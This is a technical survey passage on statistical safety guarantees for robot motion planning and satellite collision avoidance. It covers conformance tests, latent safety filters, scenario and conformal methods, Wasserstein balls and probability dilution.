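Here γ is the largest error in the model's prediction of its own state's motion, L is the steepness of the barrier function, and α is the rate at which the barrier function may fall. D is the largest possible drop in h between a reference state and another real state that looks the same in the model. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang et al., 2025) had already derived the margin for γ. Better predictions shrink γ but leave D unchanged. Since the bound on h is negative, the planner has to build both margins into the barrier function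 to guarantee safety, then check that the shifted function still satisfies the barrier condition.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reflects the same distinction in its definition of a world model, which should include every effect relevant to safety and, if feasible, over-approximate those effects conservatively.

### Does recorded behaviour fit the model?

Nobody can check every transition of a physical system, but recordings can show that a model leaves out some of the system's behavior. The most common test is reachset conformance. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) describes it for robots. Engineers run tests with known inputs, compute the set of outputs that the model can reach at each moment, and check that every measurement lies inside the corresponding set. Among the models that pass, they choose the one with the smallest reachable sets.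 *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that safety verification then means checking that these sets don't overlap the unsafe region.

Lützow and colleagues keep an existing model of the average behaviour, which may be nonlinear, and add uncertainty to its initial state, inputs, dynamics and measurements. A linear program finds the smallest uncertainty sets that cover all the recordings. They can also fit the sets to meet stricter tests. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each recorded output sequence as a whole. Simulation conformance requires this for states and outputs together, so the states must also be measured.

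A stricter test matters when a controller reacts to its measurements. Suppose a bump shifts a cart 1 m to the left or right, and the cart stays there. Two successive measurements give (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A model in which the cart switches sides between measurements gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1) instead. This model is wrong, but it passes the reachset test because it can reach the same positions as the real cart at each moment. The same is true if the cart moves by any fixed distance between the measurements.

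A controller designed on this model would measure the position y and then move the cart by y, which in the model cancels the switch and brings the cart to the centre. The real cart would end up 2 m away. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls reachset conformance necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties, but this holds for the input sequences in its definition, which don't depend on the measurements. Checking trace conformance would have shown that the model was wrong.

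Passing any of these tests proves only that the model covers the recordings. Lützow and colleagues also derive bounds on the probability that the model covers a new recording. These bounds hold for any distribution, as long as the new recording comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

### Learned world models

Researchers have no practical equations for how the sweets in an open bag move, and no formula for when they are about to spill. For problems like this, they train a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change those numbers.

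Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter on such a model in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They trained a classifier on labelled images to recognise failures. They then used reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions to approximate a Hamilton–Jacobi value function and learn a policy that avoids failure. The filter switches to this policy when the value of the next predicted state falls below a threshold.

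They first tested the filter on a simulated car whose true safe set they could compute. From 250 starting states where the car could stay safe, the filter's policy kept it safe in 240, compared with 246 for a policy trained with access to the true state. In 50 simulated runs in which a robot arm had to pick up a block between two others, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block toppled from 36% to 20%. On a real arm, a policy trained on sealed bags spilled Skittles from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled Skittles in four runs, and in three of those it spilled only one.

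For this filter to carry a worst-case guarantee, four things would have to be true:

- The latent state keeps everything relevant to safety.
- The world model predicts every possible outcome.
- The classifier never mistakes a failure for a safe state.
- The value function is never too high.

Nakamura and colleagues prove none of these and state that their implementation lacks formal assurances. Their world model isn't conservative by design either, because the value function averages over its predictions instead of taking the worst one. When they tried bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer, the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the three kinds. The review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calls such filters "indispensable empirical safeguards even without strict analytic guarantees".

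A world model can wrongly predict a harmless outcome for a situation missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this in a model trained without data on cars entering a certain obstacle. When the model simulated a car driving in, the car jumped back to a safe place. The paper's filter therefore treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It uses several networks trained to predict the next latent state and counts a transition as unfamiliar if their predictions differ too much.

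In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the robot toppled the stack in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the older filter and 20% with the new one. Runs that neither failed nor finished rose from 1% to 8%. A version that didn't separate ignorance from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but left 28% unfinished.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find a level that new data from the same source will rarely exceed. This bounds how often the filter will flag a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it will miss an unfamiliar one, which is the error that causes accidents.

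Such a miss occurred in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), where a slippery patch on the road made a simulated car 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks agreed as well inside the patch as outside, and the car crashed. The paper's own filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows. It searches a larger region around the next prediction when recent errors are larger, and acts on the lowest safety value it finds there. This filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

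They also tested the filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters.

Cao and Bansal's theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the size of the region searched. With the settings for their simulated arm, the bound is 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and it holds with 95% probability. The theorem doesn't bound the probability of an accident, which a single such step can cause, and they say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

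Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, come closer to a worst-case disturbance set. They surround each prediction with a set of alternatives, use conformal prediction to choose the set's size, and optimise the robot's actions against the worst alternative. On a real arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The set excludes latent states unlike those in the data, because otherwise the worst alternative could be a failure that could never happen. But this may also exclude real outcomes missing from the data, so the model isn't a sound abstraction.

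None of these methods can recover information that the latent state has dropped. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a ball in a simulated maze that also contained a block. The filter received the ball's position and speed directly, but information about the block came only from camera images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian built filters on three kinds of latent state and calibrated each to accept 2% of hazardous actions.

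| Latent state | All hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| From a world model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| From a separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the one on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. It stayed near the target because it was stricter about everything else. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, it never classified both scenes correctly. The separate network did so in 86% of pairs, and with its filter the planner reached as many goals as with no filter. Wall collisions fell from 37% of runs to 6%, and collisions with the block from 11% to 1%.

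After calibration, the probability of accepting a new hazard is provably at most 2% for any latent state, averaged over calibration sets and over hazards like those in the data. The 2% bound isn't guaranteed for each kind of hazard. It also doesn't cover the runs with the planner, because the calibration data came from random actions, and a planner's actions may produce a different mix of hazards.

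## How much data does a guarantee need when the distribution is unknown?

A planner often does not know the distribution of the disturbances and has only records of earlier runs. These records can support a guarantee, but the number of records limits how small a violation probability the planner can guarantee.

Suppose a plan breaks a limit with probability p on each run, independently of the others. The probability of N runs without a violation is (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the probability of three million runs without a violation is 0.999999^3,000,000, or about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, an engineer therefore needs about three million runs without a violation. Showing that p is below ε with the same confidence takes about 3/ε such runs.

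A single failure raises the required number of runs to about 4.7 million. *Computational study of a chance constrained portfolio selection problem* (Pagnoncelli, Ahmed and Shapiro) gives the rule for any number of failures k. The upper limit on the failure probability p is the largest value at which the probability of k or fewer failures in N runs is at least β, where β is 5% for 95% confidence.

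For a limit of 1%, the test requires 299 runs without a failure. The corridor robot fails on about 0.15% of its trips, so it has only a 64% chance of passing, even though its failure rate is almost seven times lower than the limit.

Pagnoncelli and colleagues also require the test runs to be independent of the procedure that produced the plan. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 policies on 299 trips each, and every policy fails on 1% of trips. About 50 of them will pass by luck. If the engineer picks one of these 50 and reports its perfect record, that record is not evidence that the policy fails on less than 1% of trips.

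Getting below this floor requires knowing more about the system than whether each run succeeded. For example, a hundred measured pushes can estimate the robot's standard deviation to within about 15%, and the normal formula then gives violation probabilities far below one in a hundred. But those probabilities depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, which a hundred pushes can't confirm.

### Planning against sampled cases

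The scenario approach uses samples to find a plan, not just to test one. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, draw N disturbances at random and choose the plan that minimizes the objective while satisfying the constraints for all of them. In a control problem, each sample can be a whole sequence of disturbances, which gives a joint constraint. The planner doesn't need to know the distribution, because recorded disturbances work as well as simulated ones.

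The solver fits the plan to the samples, so the samples are not independent of the plan. The overfitting is limited because only a few samples affect the solution. A sample is a support constraint if removing it would change the solution. A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints, however many samples the planner draws.

To bound the average violation probability, we can draw one more sample, for N + 1 in total. If the plan based on the first N samples violates the new one, then adding the new sample changes the solution, which makes it a support constraint of the larger problem. At most d of the N + 1 samples are support constraints, and the new one is as likely as any other to be among them. The average violation probability is therefore at most d/(N + 1).

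This average covers all the sets of samples the planner might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a much worse plan. The full guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − β over the samples drawn, the plan's true violation probability p is at most ε. Calafiore and Campi first derived this from the average by Markov's inequality, which requires N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 samples. For ε = 1%, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, that is about a billion.

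Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, reduced this to a few thousand with the bound

P( p > ε ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of at most d − 1 failures in N runs that each fail with probability ε. Optimising over d variables therefore takes as much data as testing a fixed plan that fails d − 1 times. With d = 1, the number of samples is the same as for a test without failures.

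No better bound holds for all convex problems, because this one is exact for problems that always have d support constraints. Campi and Garatti give the example of the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. The three variables are the strip's slope, height and width. With a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from.

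A simpler sufficient condition, which *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses for a controller built from recorded data, is

N ≥ (2/ε) ( ln(1/β) + d ).

Suppose a plan has d = 10 decision variables and we want its probability of violating the constraints to be at most ε = 1%, with at most a β = 10⁻⁶ chance that this guarantee fails. The simple condition N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) then requires 4,764 samples, while Campi and Garatti's formula requires about 3,260. A robot that plans 100 separate inputs has d = 100 and needs 22,764 samples under the simple condition.

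Extra confidence requires few additional samples because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. At ε = 1% and d = 10, reducing β from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ raises the exact requirement from 2,942 samples to about 3,260. Keeping β at 10⁻⁵ and reducing ε to 0.1% instead raises it to 29,513. Reducing β doesn't lower the limit ε on the probability of violation, even though a very small β can look impressive in a safety claim.

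The samples also give almost no information about events much rarer than ε. Calafiore and Campi describe a problem in which guarding against a disturbance with a probability of one in a million raises the cost of a worst-case plan from zero to a million. A planner with 4,764 samples has only a 0.5% chance of seeing that disturbance, so it will nearly always choose the zero-cost plan, which satisfies the chance constraint.

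### Non-convex problems

Obstacles make the problem non-convex, and the number of support constraints can then exceed d. A sample can also affect the final plan without being near it. For example, if one sampled pedestrian blocks the passage on the left, the robot goes right. The plan stays far from that pedestrian, but removing the sample would send the robot left.

*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) explains that the bound from scenario theory depends on the smallest set of samples that would alone lead to the same solution, so it is available only after the planner has solved the problem. Finding a small set may require removing samples one at a time and solving the non-convex problem again each time. The pedestrian planner of de Groot and colleagues used such a bound when it allowed at most ten samples to affect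 a plan. The box-sampling method avoids this difficulty by fixing its disturbance set before planning.

Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *CC-VPSTO*, consider scenario methods too cautious for fast replanning. The simplest alternative is to accept any plan that fails on at most a fraction ε of the samples, but this is too optimistic because the optimiser tends to find plans that suit the samples by luck. *CC-VPSTO* therefore lowers the permitted fraction by a safety margin. With a limit of 5%, 100 samples and 95% confidence, the exact binomial rule allows only one failure, whereas the simple rule would allow five.

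Their guarantee assumes that the plan is independent of the samples, which isn't strictly true when an optimiser has used those samples to choose the plan. In such cases they treat the method as a heuristic and rely on tests, including one in which a real robot arm had to cross a conveyor belt without hitting a moving box.

### Conformal prediction

If a fixed method produces the plans, a planner can measure how far real runs deviate from them and use the result as a margin. Conformal prediction gives a simple rule for this. The planner carries out N calibration runs and gives each a score, such as the largest distance from the planned path. It then sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the margin q, where

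k = (1 − ε)(N + 1), rounded up.

If a new run comes from the same source as the other N, its score is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof uses only the ranking of the scores. The new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the joint ranking, so it is among the lowest k with probability at least k/(N + 1).

The guarantee requires the runs to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but the steps within one trip usually aren't, because an error at one step affects the next. A planner can avoid this problem by scoring each trip as a whole, which also makes the guarantee cover the whole trip without Boole's inequality.

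For ε = 1%, the guarantee needs at least 99 calibration runs. With 99 runs, k is 99 and the margin is the largest score. With 98 runs, k is still 99 but there is no 99th score, so no finite margin has the guarantee. For ε = one in a million, the minimum is 999,999 runs.

The 99 calibration runs are a third of the 299 needed for a direct test because they give a weaker guarantee. The 1% violation probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs. About 37% of sets of 99 runs (0.99⁹⁹) give a margin whose true violation probability is above 1%. If the margin is the largest of 299 scores, this happens for 5% of sets. Calafiore and Campi's bound on the average violation probability is also 1% for 99 samples and one decision variable, the margin.

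### A margin for an unknown robot

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies the rule to a robot with unknown dynamics. The planner has an approximate model and can run the real robot during calibration. The method treats each planning problem (a map, a start, a goal and a time limit) as one data point and assumes that future problems come from the same distribution.

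For each calibration problem, the score is the largest distance between the predicted and real states, over all times and all plans that solve the problem in the model. The planner takes the margin q from these scores, tightens the limits and shrinks the goal by q, and solves the resulting problem with any planning method.

They tested this on random maps with five round obstacles. One robot was a simulated car that drove 5% to 20% slower than its model assumed. The other was a simulated drone with six state variables, random gusts and a neural network as its model. For each robot, they calibrated on 100 problems and tested on another 100.

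Raising the required probability from 30% to 90% increased the share of the drone's plans that reached the goal safely from about 80% to 100%. Plans made without a margin succeeded about 55% of the time on the same problems. The car's plans also succeeded more often than required. However, the planner found plans for fewer problems as the margin grew. The method is conservative partly because it uses the same margin at every step, although the deviation starts at zero and builds up later.

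The guarantee is an average over problems, so a robot with a 90% guarantee could fail every time on one kind of map if that kind is rare enough.

### A margin that depends on the controller

The margin can be smaller if the robot corrects its deviations. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2025) starts with a controller that pulls the system towards its planned path at a rate λ. A neural network predicts the unknown part of the dynamics, and the controller cancels as much of it as it can. A run's score is the largest uncancelled part at any time during the run.

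If this remainder never exceeds s, the distance D from the planned path satisfies

dD/dt ≤ −λD + cs,

where c depends on how one measures the distance. If D starts at or below cs/λ, it stays there, because at that distance the controller's pull is at least as strong as the remainder. The planner replaces s with the conformal margin and gets a tube that contains the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. Faster correction or better prediction makes the tube narrower.

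Wei and colleagues trained the network on 1,260 simulated runs of a system with three state variables and calibrated it on another 540. With ε = 5%, the margin was the 514th smallest score. In 245 test runs, the system stayed inside the tube 96.7% of the time. Without the network, most runs left it. They also simulated an aircraft flying around obstacles, and all ten runs stayed in the tube. Ten runs are weak evidence for a 95% guarantee, because a true success rate of 75% would produce ten successes in ten runs more than 5% of the time.

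### When the planner changes the distribution

Calibration data come from runs under the old plans, but the planner usually uses the resulting margin to make new plans. Suppose the corridor robot collects its calibration runs on a rough floor and gets a margin of 0.2 m. With this margin, the planner finds a shortcut across a polished floor, where the robot slips twice as far. The new runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the 1% guarantee doesn't apply to them.

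If the probability of every event differs by at most κ between the old and new distributions of the score, the violation probability rises by at most κ. But for a 1% guarantee, even a κ of 1% can double the violation probability, and establishing that κ is this small requires a lot of data from the new plans.

Natraj and colleagues define the score as the largest deviation over all feasible plans, so the plan the planner later chooses can't exceed it. Their proof uses this maximum, but it is too hard to compute, so their experiments used the largest deviation among ten sampled plans instead. The planner may choose a plan with a larger deviation than any of the ten, so the proof doesn't cover the margins they tested.

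The reported success rates also involve a selection effect, because they count only the problems for which the planner returned a plan. The theorem instead bounds the probability, over all problems, that the planner returns a plan and the plan fails. If the planner returns plans for half the problems, a 10% bound allows 20% of those plans to fail. Natraj and colleagues expect the 10% bound to hold for the returned plans too. This doesn't follow from the theorem, although every returned plan for the drone succeeded at that level.

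Wei and colleagues acknowledge that tightening the limits may break exchangeability. They suggest splitting the calibration data, using one half to set the tube for planning and the other to calibrate again. The second half helps only if its runs follow plans made with the new tube. Even then, the second calibration may give a wider tube than the planner used. That tube correctly describes the runs, but the runs may no longer fit between the obstacles. Planning with the wider tube would change the runs again. It is safe to stop when the second tube is no wider than the first, but a planner that repeats the procedure until this happens also has to account for the repeated attempts.

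In a linear system with a fixed correction, the deviations don't depend on the plan, so old runs remain valid for any new path. The scenario approach similarly requires that the plan not influence the disturbances it samples. A pedestrian who steps aside when the robot approaches violates this condition, and Brudermüller and colleagues exclude uncertainty that depends on the robot's state. If none of these conditions holds, the planner can still test the final plan on fresh runs, which takes 3/ε runs for each plan.

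### A ball of distributions around the data

Another approach is to learn the whole distribution approximately and plan for every distribution that might be the true one. These candidate distributions form an ambiguity set. One choice is all distributions with a given mean and variance, which leads to the wide Cantelli margins. More data doesn't shrink this set much, because many distributions share the same mean and variance.

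A Wasserstein ball does shrink. It contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the recorded samples. If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other.

Checking a fixed plan against the whole ball is easy. The worst distribution moves the samples that are closest to breaking a limit across it, until it has used up the distance r. As Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, explain, a plan passes exactly when

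(1/N) × (sum of the εN smallest distances to a violation) ≥ r.

At a single step, the worst 1% of errors leave the corridor robot an average of 0.17 m from the nearest wall. Shifting those errors enough to cross the wall moves the distribution by an average of 0.01 × 0.17 m = 1.7 mm, so the robot passes a 1% limit only if r is at most 1.7 mm.

Finding the best plan is much harder than checking one, so planners usually use approximations. Chen and colleagues show that the two most common ones, CVaR and Boole's inequality, can both give plans arbitrarily far from the best, and that neither is always better. CVaR is exact if the best plan breaks no limit on any recorded sample.

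### How large must the ball be?

Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, compute a radius that contains the true distribution with a stated confidence:

r = g + φ √( ln(1/β) / (2N) ).

The term g bounds the average distance between N samples and the distribution they came from, and φ is the largest possible distance between two outcomes. The full formula also gives up a little confidence because g is estimated from the data. If the robot's pushes never exceed 0.4 m, its error stays within 0.8 m of the centre line and φ is 1.6 m. For β = 0.1%, it then takes about three million samples to reduce the second term alone to 1.7 mm.

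Conformal prediction needs far fewer runs than the ball does because it estimates a single number for one kind of run. The ball has to capture the whole distribution, but it then works for any plan whose errors follow that distribution.

The number of dimensions, n, matters even more. When n is greater than two, g shrinks roughly as N^(−1/n), so halving it takes 16 times as much data in four dimensions and 256 times as much in eight. (Gracia and colleagues print the rate as N^(−n), apparently by mistake.) To reduce the data needed, they learn separate balls for only the quantities that the limits apply to, such as a drone's position in the plane.

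A ball also describes only one time step. To reuse it at a later step, the planner must enlarge it by the distance that the distribution can move in between. For the corridor robot, the mean size of a push is 0.08 m, and half of each error survives to the next step. If the planner measures the errors at step τ, the radius for all later steps grows by at most

0.08 × (0.5^τ + 0.5^(τ+1) + …) = 0.16 × 0.5^τ metres.

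A ball measured at step 1 may grow by 8 cm, which makes it useless, but one measured at step 10 grows by only 0.16 mm, because by then the errors have almost reached their long-run distribution. If the robot didn't correct its errors, the bound would grow by 8 cm at every step without limit. The method therefore requires a correction that makes errors die out. With that correction, a few measured balls cover an infinite horizon.

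Gracia and colleagues used 100 million simulated runs, measured the errors at 20 time steps and set β to 0.1%. Their planner grows a tree of possible paths and checks each new point against the ball. Because the exact check is slow, the planner first tries a faster one with a ball-shaped margin, and it learns from experience when the exact check is worth the time.

They compared it with two planners that use only the mean and covariance, one of which also allocates risk among obstacles. The table shows how often each found a valid plan within 300 seconds, in 100 attempts on a system with four state variables.

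| Map and noise | Mean and covariance | The same with risk allocation | Wasserstein balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles, normal | 13% | 25% | 81% |
| Random obstacles, non-normal | 3% | 9% | 76% |
| Gap of width 0.5, non-normal | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gap of width 0.3, normal | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gap of width 0.3, non-normal | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gap of width 0.18, normal | 0% | 0% | 97% |

On maps with plenty of room, all three planners almost always succeeded, and the simpler ones were often faster. On a map with scattered obstacles, the basic planner took 0.01 s on average and the new planner took 4.5 s. The new planner also found plans for a drone with eight state variables in every attempt, taking four to ten seconds on average.

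In simulation, the plans for the four-variable system succeeded in 99% to 100% of runs. Gracia and colleagues give the required probability of safety as 0.01, but the results suggest they mean a 1% limit on violations. This limit applies to each step separately, while the 99.9% confidence covers all steps together. A simulator can produce 100 million runs, but a real robot completing one run a minute would need 190 years to produce as many.

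The table below compares the methods. The second column shows how much data each method needs for a 1% limit, except in the last row, where it shows the number of runs in the tests.

| Method | Data | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a fixed plan | 299 runs without a failure, for 95% confidence | Independent runs under the conditions of use | The plan's violation probability is below the limit, with confidence 1 − β | Choosing the plan with the same runs |
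| Scenario approach | 4,764 samples for d = 10, β = 10⁻⁶ | A convex problem and independent samples | The same, for the plan that the solver finds | Disturbances that react to the plan |
| Conformal prediction | At least 99 runs | Exchangeable runs | A new run's score stays within the margin, on average over calibration sets | New plans or conditions that change the scores |
| Conformal constraint tightening | At least 99 planning problems | Exchangeable problems and a score that covers every feasible plan | The planner rarely returns a plan that fails, on average over problems | Sampled plans that miss the largest deviation |
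| Conformal contraction | At least 99 runs | Exchangeable runs and a controller that shrinks errors | The whole run stays in the tube, on average over calibration sets | Tightened limits that change the runs |
| Wasserstein balls | 100 million runs | Linear dynamics, errors that die out, and independent noise with known bounds | The limit holds at each step, with confidence 1 − β for all steps together | Noise that exceeds its bounds or changes over time |

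## When does a small computed probability fail to mean a small risk?

Poor data usually forces a planner to keep wider margins. When satellite operators check for collisions, it can have the opposite effect.

Suppose tracking predicts that a satellite and a piece of debris will pass 200 m apart, and that they collide if their centres come within 20 m. The prediction error is normal, with standard deviation σ in each direction of the plane in which they pass. The collision probability is then the share of this distribution that falls inside a circle of radius R = 20 m, centred d = 200 m away. When σ is much larger than R, this is about

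(R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²).

The probability peaks at about 0.4% when σ = d/√2 = 141 m. Operators commonly move a satellite if the probability exceeds 0.01%, so they would move it in this case. If σ is 2 km, the probability falls to 0.005% and they would not move it, even though neither object has changed course.

The last column of this table shows how likely a predicted distance of 200 m or more would be if the objects were going to just touch.

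| σ | Computed collision probability | Chance of such a prediction on a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.003% | 0.06% |
| 141 m | 0.37% | 37% |
| 2 km | 0.005% | 99.5% |

The computed probability is low in the first row because the tracking data, with a σ of 50 m, almost rule out a collision. It is also low in the last row, where σ is 2 km, but there the data give almost no information about whether a collision will happen.

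Engineers call this effect probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, explain that it makes sense when the path is random. If two satellites are certain to collide and one fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, a stronger push does make a collision less likely. But in most passes the paths are nearly fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the operator's imperfect knowledge of them.

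Dilution also requires the dangerous region to be bounded. It affects a robot that is unsure where a thin pillar stands, but not the corridor robot, for which everything beyond a wall is a violation and more uncertainty only raises the computed risk.

### An alarm that cannot go off

With a σ of 2 km, even a predicted direct hit gives a probability of only 0.005%, so no tracking result can set off the alarm. For two objects heading straight at each other, an alarm level of p misses the collision with probability

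2σ²p/R²,

until this reaches 1. For R = 20 m and p = 0.01%, the alarm misses one head-on collision in eight at a σ of 500 m, half of them at 1 km, and all of them above 1.41 km.

Balch and colleagues made the same calculation for an earlier NASA alarm level of 0.044%. An alarm set at that level would miss 9% of head-on collisions when σ was ten times the combined radius, 35% at twenty times, and all of them above 34 times. Uncertainties this large are common. They are usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres for predictions made more than a week ahead.

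Their false confidence theorem generalises the problem. It covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density over an unknown quantity. Whatever the true value is, there is some false statement that the method will almost always rate as almost certain. The proof uses a region around the true value that is too small to hold much probability. The statement that the value lies outside this region is false, but it gets nearly all the probability. The proof works for any amount of data.

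The theorem alone shouldn't worry anyone much, because most of the statements it affects are of no practical interest. Balch and colleagues say one has to check case by case whether it affects an important one. For satellites, it affects the important statement "they will not collide", because the collision region is tiny compared with the tracking error.

One proposal is to draw an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position and move the satellite whenever the gap between the two ellipsoids is smaller than the objects' combined radius. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, this rule misses at most 0.227% of collisions, even if the two tracking errors are related. The rule applies the earlier covering argument to positions instead of disturbances.

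Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, keep a single number but calibrate it differently. That number is their confidence in a collision, shown in the last column of the table above. They simulated two objects barely on a collision course. Their method gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of the simulated data sets, however noisy the data, whereas the standard method gave a miss probability above 95% more often as the noise grew. In one example, the standard collision probability was just under 5%, while their confidence in a collision was 22%.

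### NASA's answer

The figure of 0.005% is also correct on average if the true distances in a large number of passes are spread evenly over an area much wider than 2 km. Of a million passes with a predicted distance of 200 m and a σ of 2 km, about 50 will then end in a collision, and the alarm won't go off for any of them. Poor tracking makes no pass safer and leaves the operator unable to tell these 50 from the rest.

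The probability therefore depends on the data as much as on the pass. NASA and the US military can compute different values for the same pass. Newman (2025) writes in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* that neither value is wrong, because the two organizations use different data.

NASA's collision-risk programme defended the standard method in 2019, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* by Hejduk, Snow and Newman. They accept that a low probability computed from poor data does not prove safety. But they argue that an operator should have evidence of danger before moving a satellite, because a manoeuvre interrupts the mission and a thruster can stick. They add that operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which makes up about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite.

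They also counted how often the alternatives would have required action, using about 11,000 past passes of twelve NASA satellites. Two days before the closest approach, about when operators must decide, 48 passes had diluted probabilities that still exceeded 1 in 10,000. A rule that uses the highest probability any σ could give would have required action in 95 cases. Keeping the satellite outside a 95% ellipse would have required action in 364.

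The argument from untracked debris seems weak because accepting an unavoidable risk is no reason to accept an avoidable one. A better argument is the practical one that when σ is 2 km, a satellite has to move a long way to be clearly safe, and the next tracking update may show that the move was unnecessary. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, also warn that if engineers add caution at every step of a calculation, nobody knows how cautious the result is.

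More tracking helps whether collision risk is judged by the standard probability or by a statistical test. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, compared the two methods on 76,225 real passes, using data from about 12 hours before each pass. The standard method flagged 315 passes at a level of 1 in 10,000. The test, which flags a pass unless the data rule out a collision at that level, flagged the same 315 and 11,261 more. When they reduced every standard deviation to a tenth of its value, the test flagged only 1,791. No pass ended in a collision, so the comparison can't show which method is better at detecting real collisions.

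In its current handbook, NASA (2026) still recommends the collision probability as the main measure and 1 in 10,000 as the threshold for action. It also tells operators to check whether the data are good enough to act on, and to act if the predicted distance is below the combined radius. The distance rule does little against dilution, because with a σ of 2 km, a head-on collision has only a 0.005% chance of producing a predicted distance that small.

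### A graze and a crash

A chance constraint counts all violations equally, regardless of severity. Brushing a wall counts as much toward the limit ε as an equally likely collision at full speed. NASA's handbook makes some allowance for severity. Under its guidance, an operator with too many dangerous passes to avoid them all may use a probability limit of 1 in 1,000 for collisions that would create little debris.

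In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner pays to make up for each shortfall after it happens. They called chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a grid operator buys generating capacity at cost c per unit, and each unit of unmet demand costs q. The operator should keep buying until one more unit costs as much as it is expected to save:

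c = q · P(demand > capacity).

A chance constraint with ε = c/q gives the same plan. An ε of 5%, for example, implies that a missing unit costs 20 times as much as an extra unit of capacity. But if the price of capacity doubles, a cost-minimizing operator will accept shortages 10% of the time, while the chance constraint still limits them to 5%. The two methods were mathematically equivalent at the old price but not economically equivalent, a distinction Hogan and colleagues took from earlier work by Garstka.

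Better information can also appear to do harm. Suppose demand is 100 units on 96% of days and 200 on the rest, and the operator must meet it with 95% probability. Without a forecast, the operator can satisfy this constraint by supplying 100 units every day. If the constraint must hold given each day's forecast, a perfect forecast forces the operator to supply 200 units on 4% of days, which raises the average cost. Satellite operators have the same incentive to avoid information, since better tracking can force them to make a manoeuvre that poor tracking would have spared them. The problem disappears if the constraint applies to the average over all forecasts, because the operator can then ignore the forecast and do no worse than without it.

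R. A. Blau published examples of this kind in 1974. They were still in dispute in 1987, when *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* argued that a proposed resolution solved a different problem.

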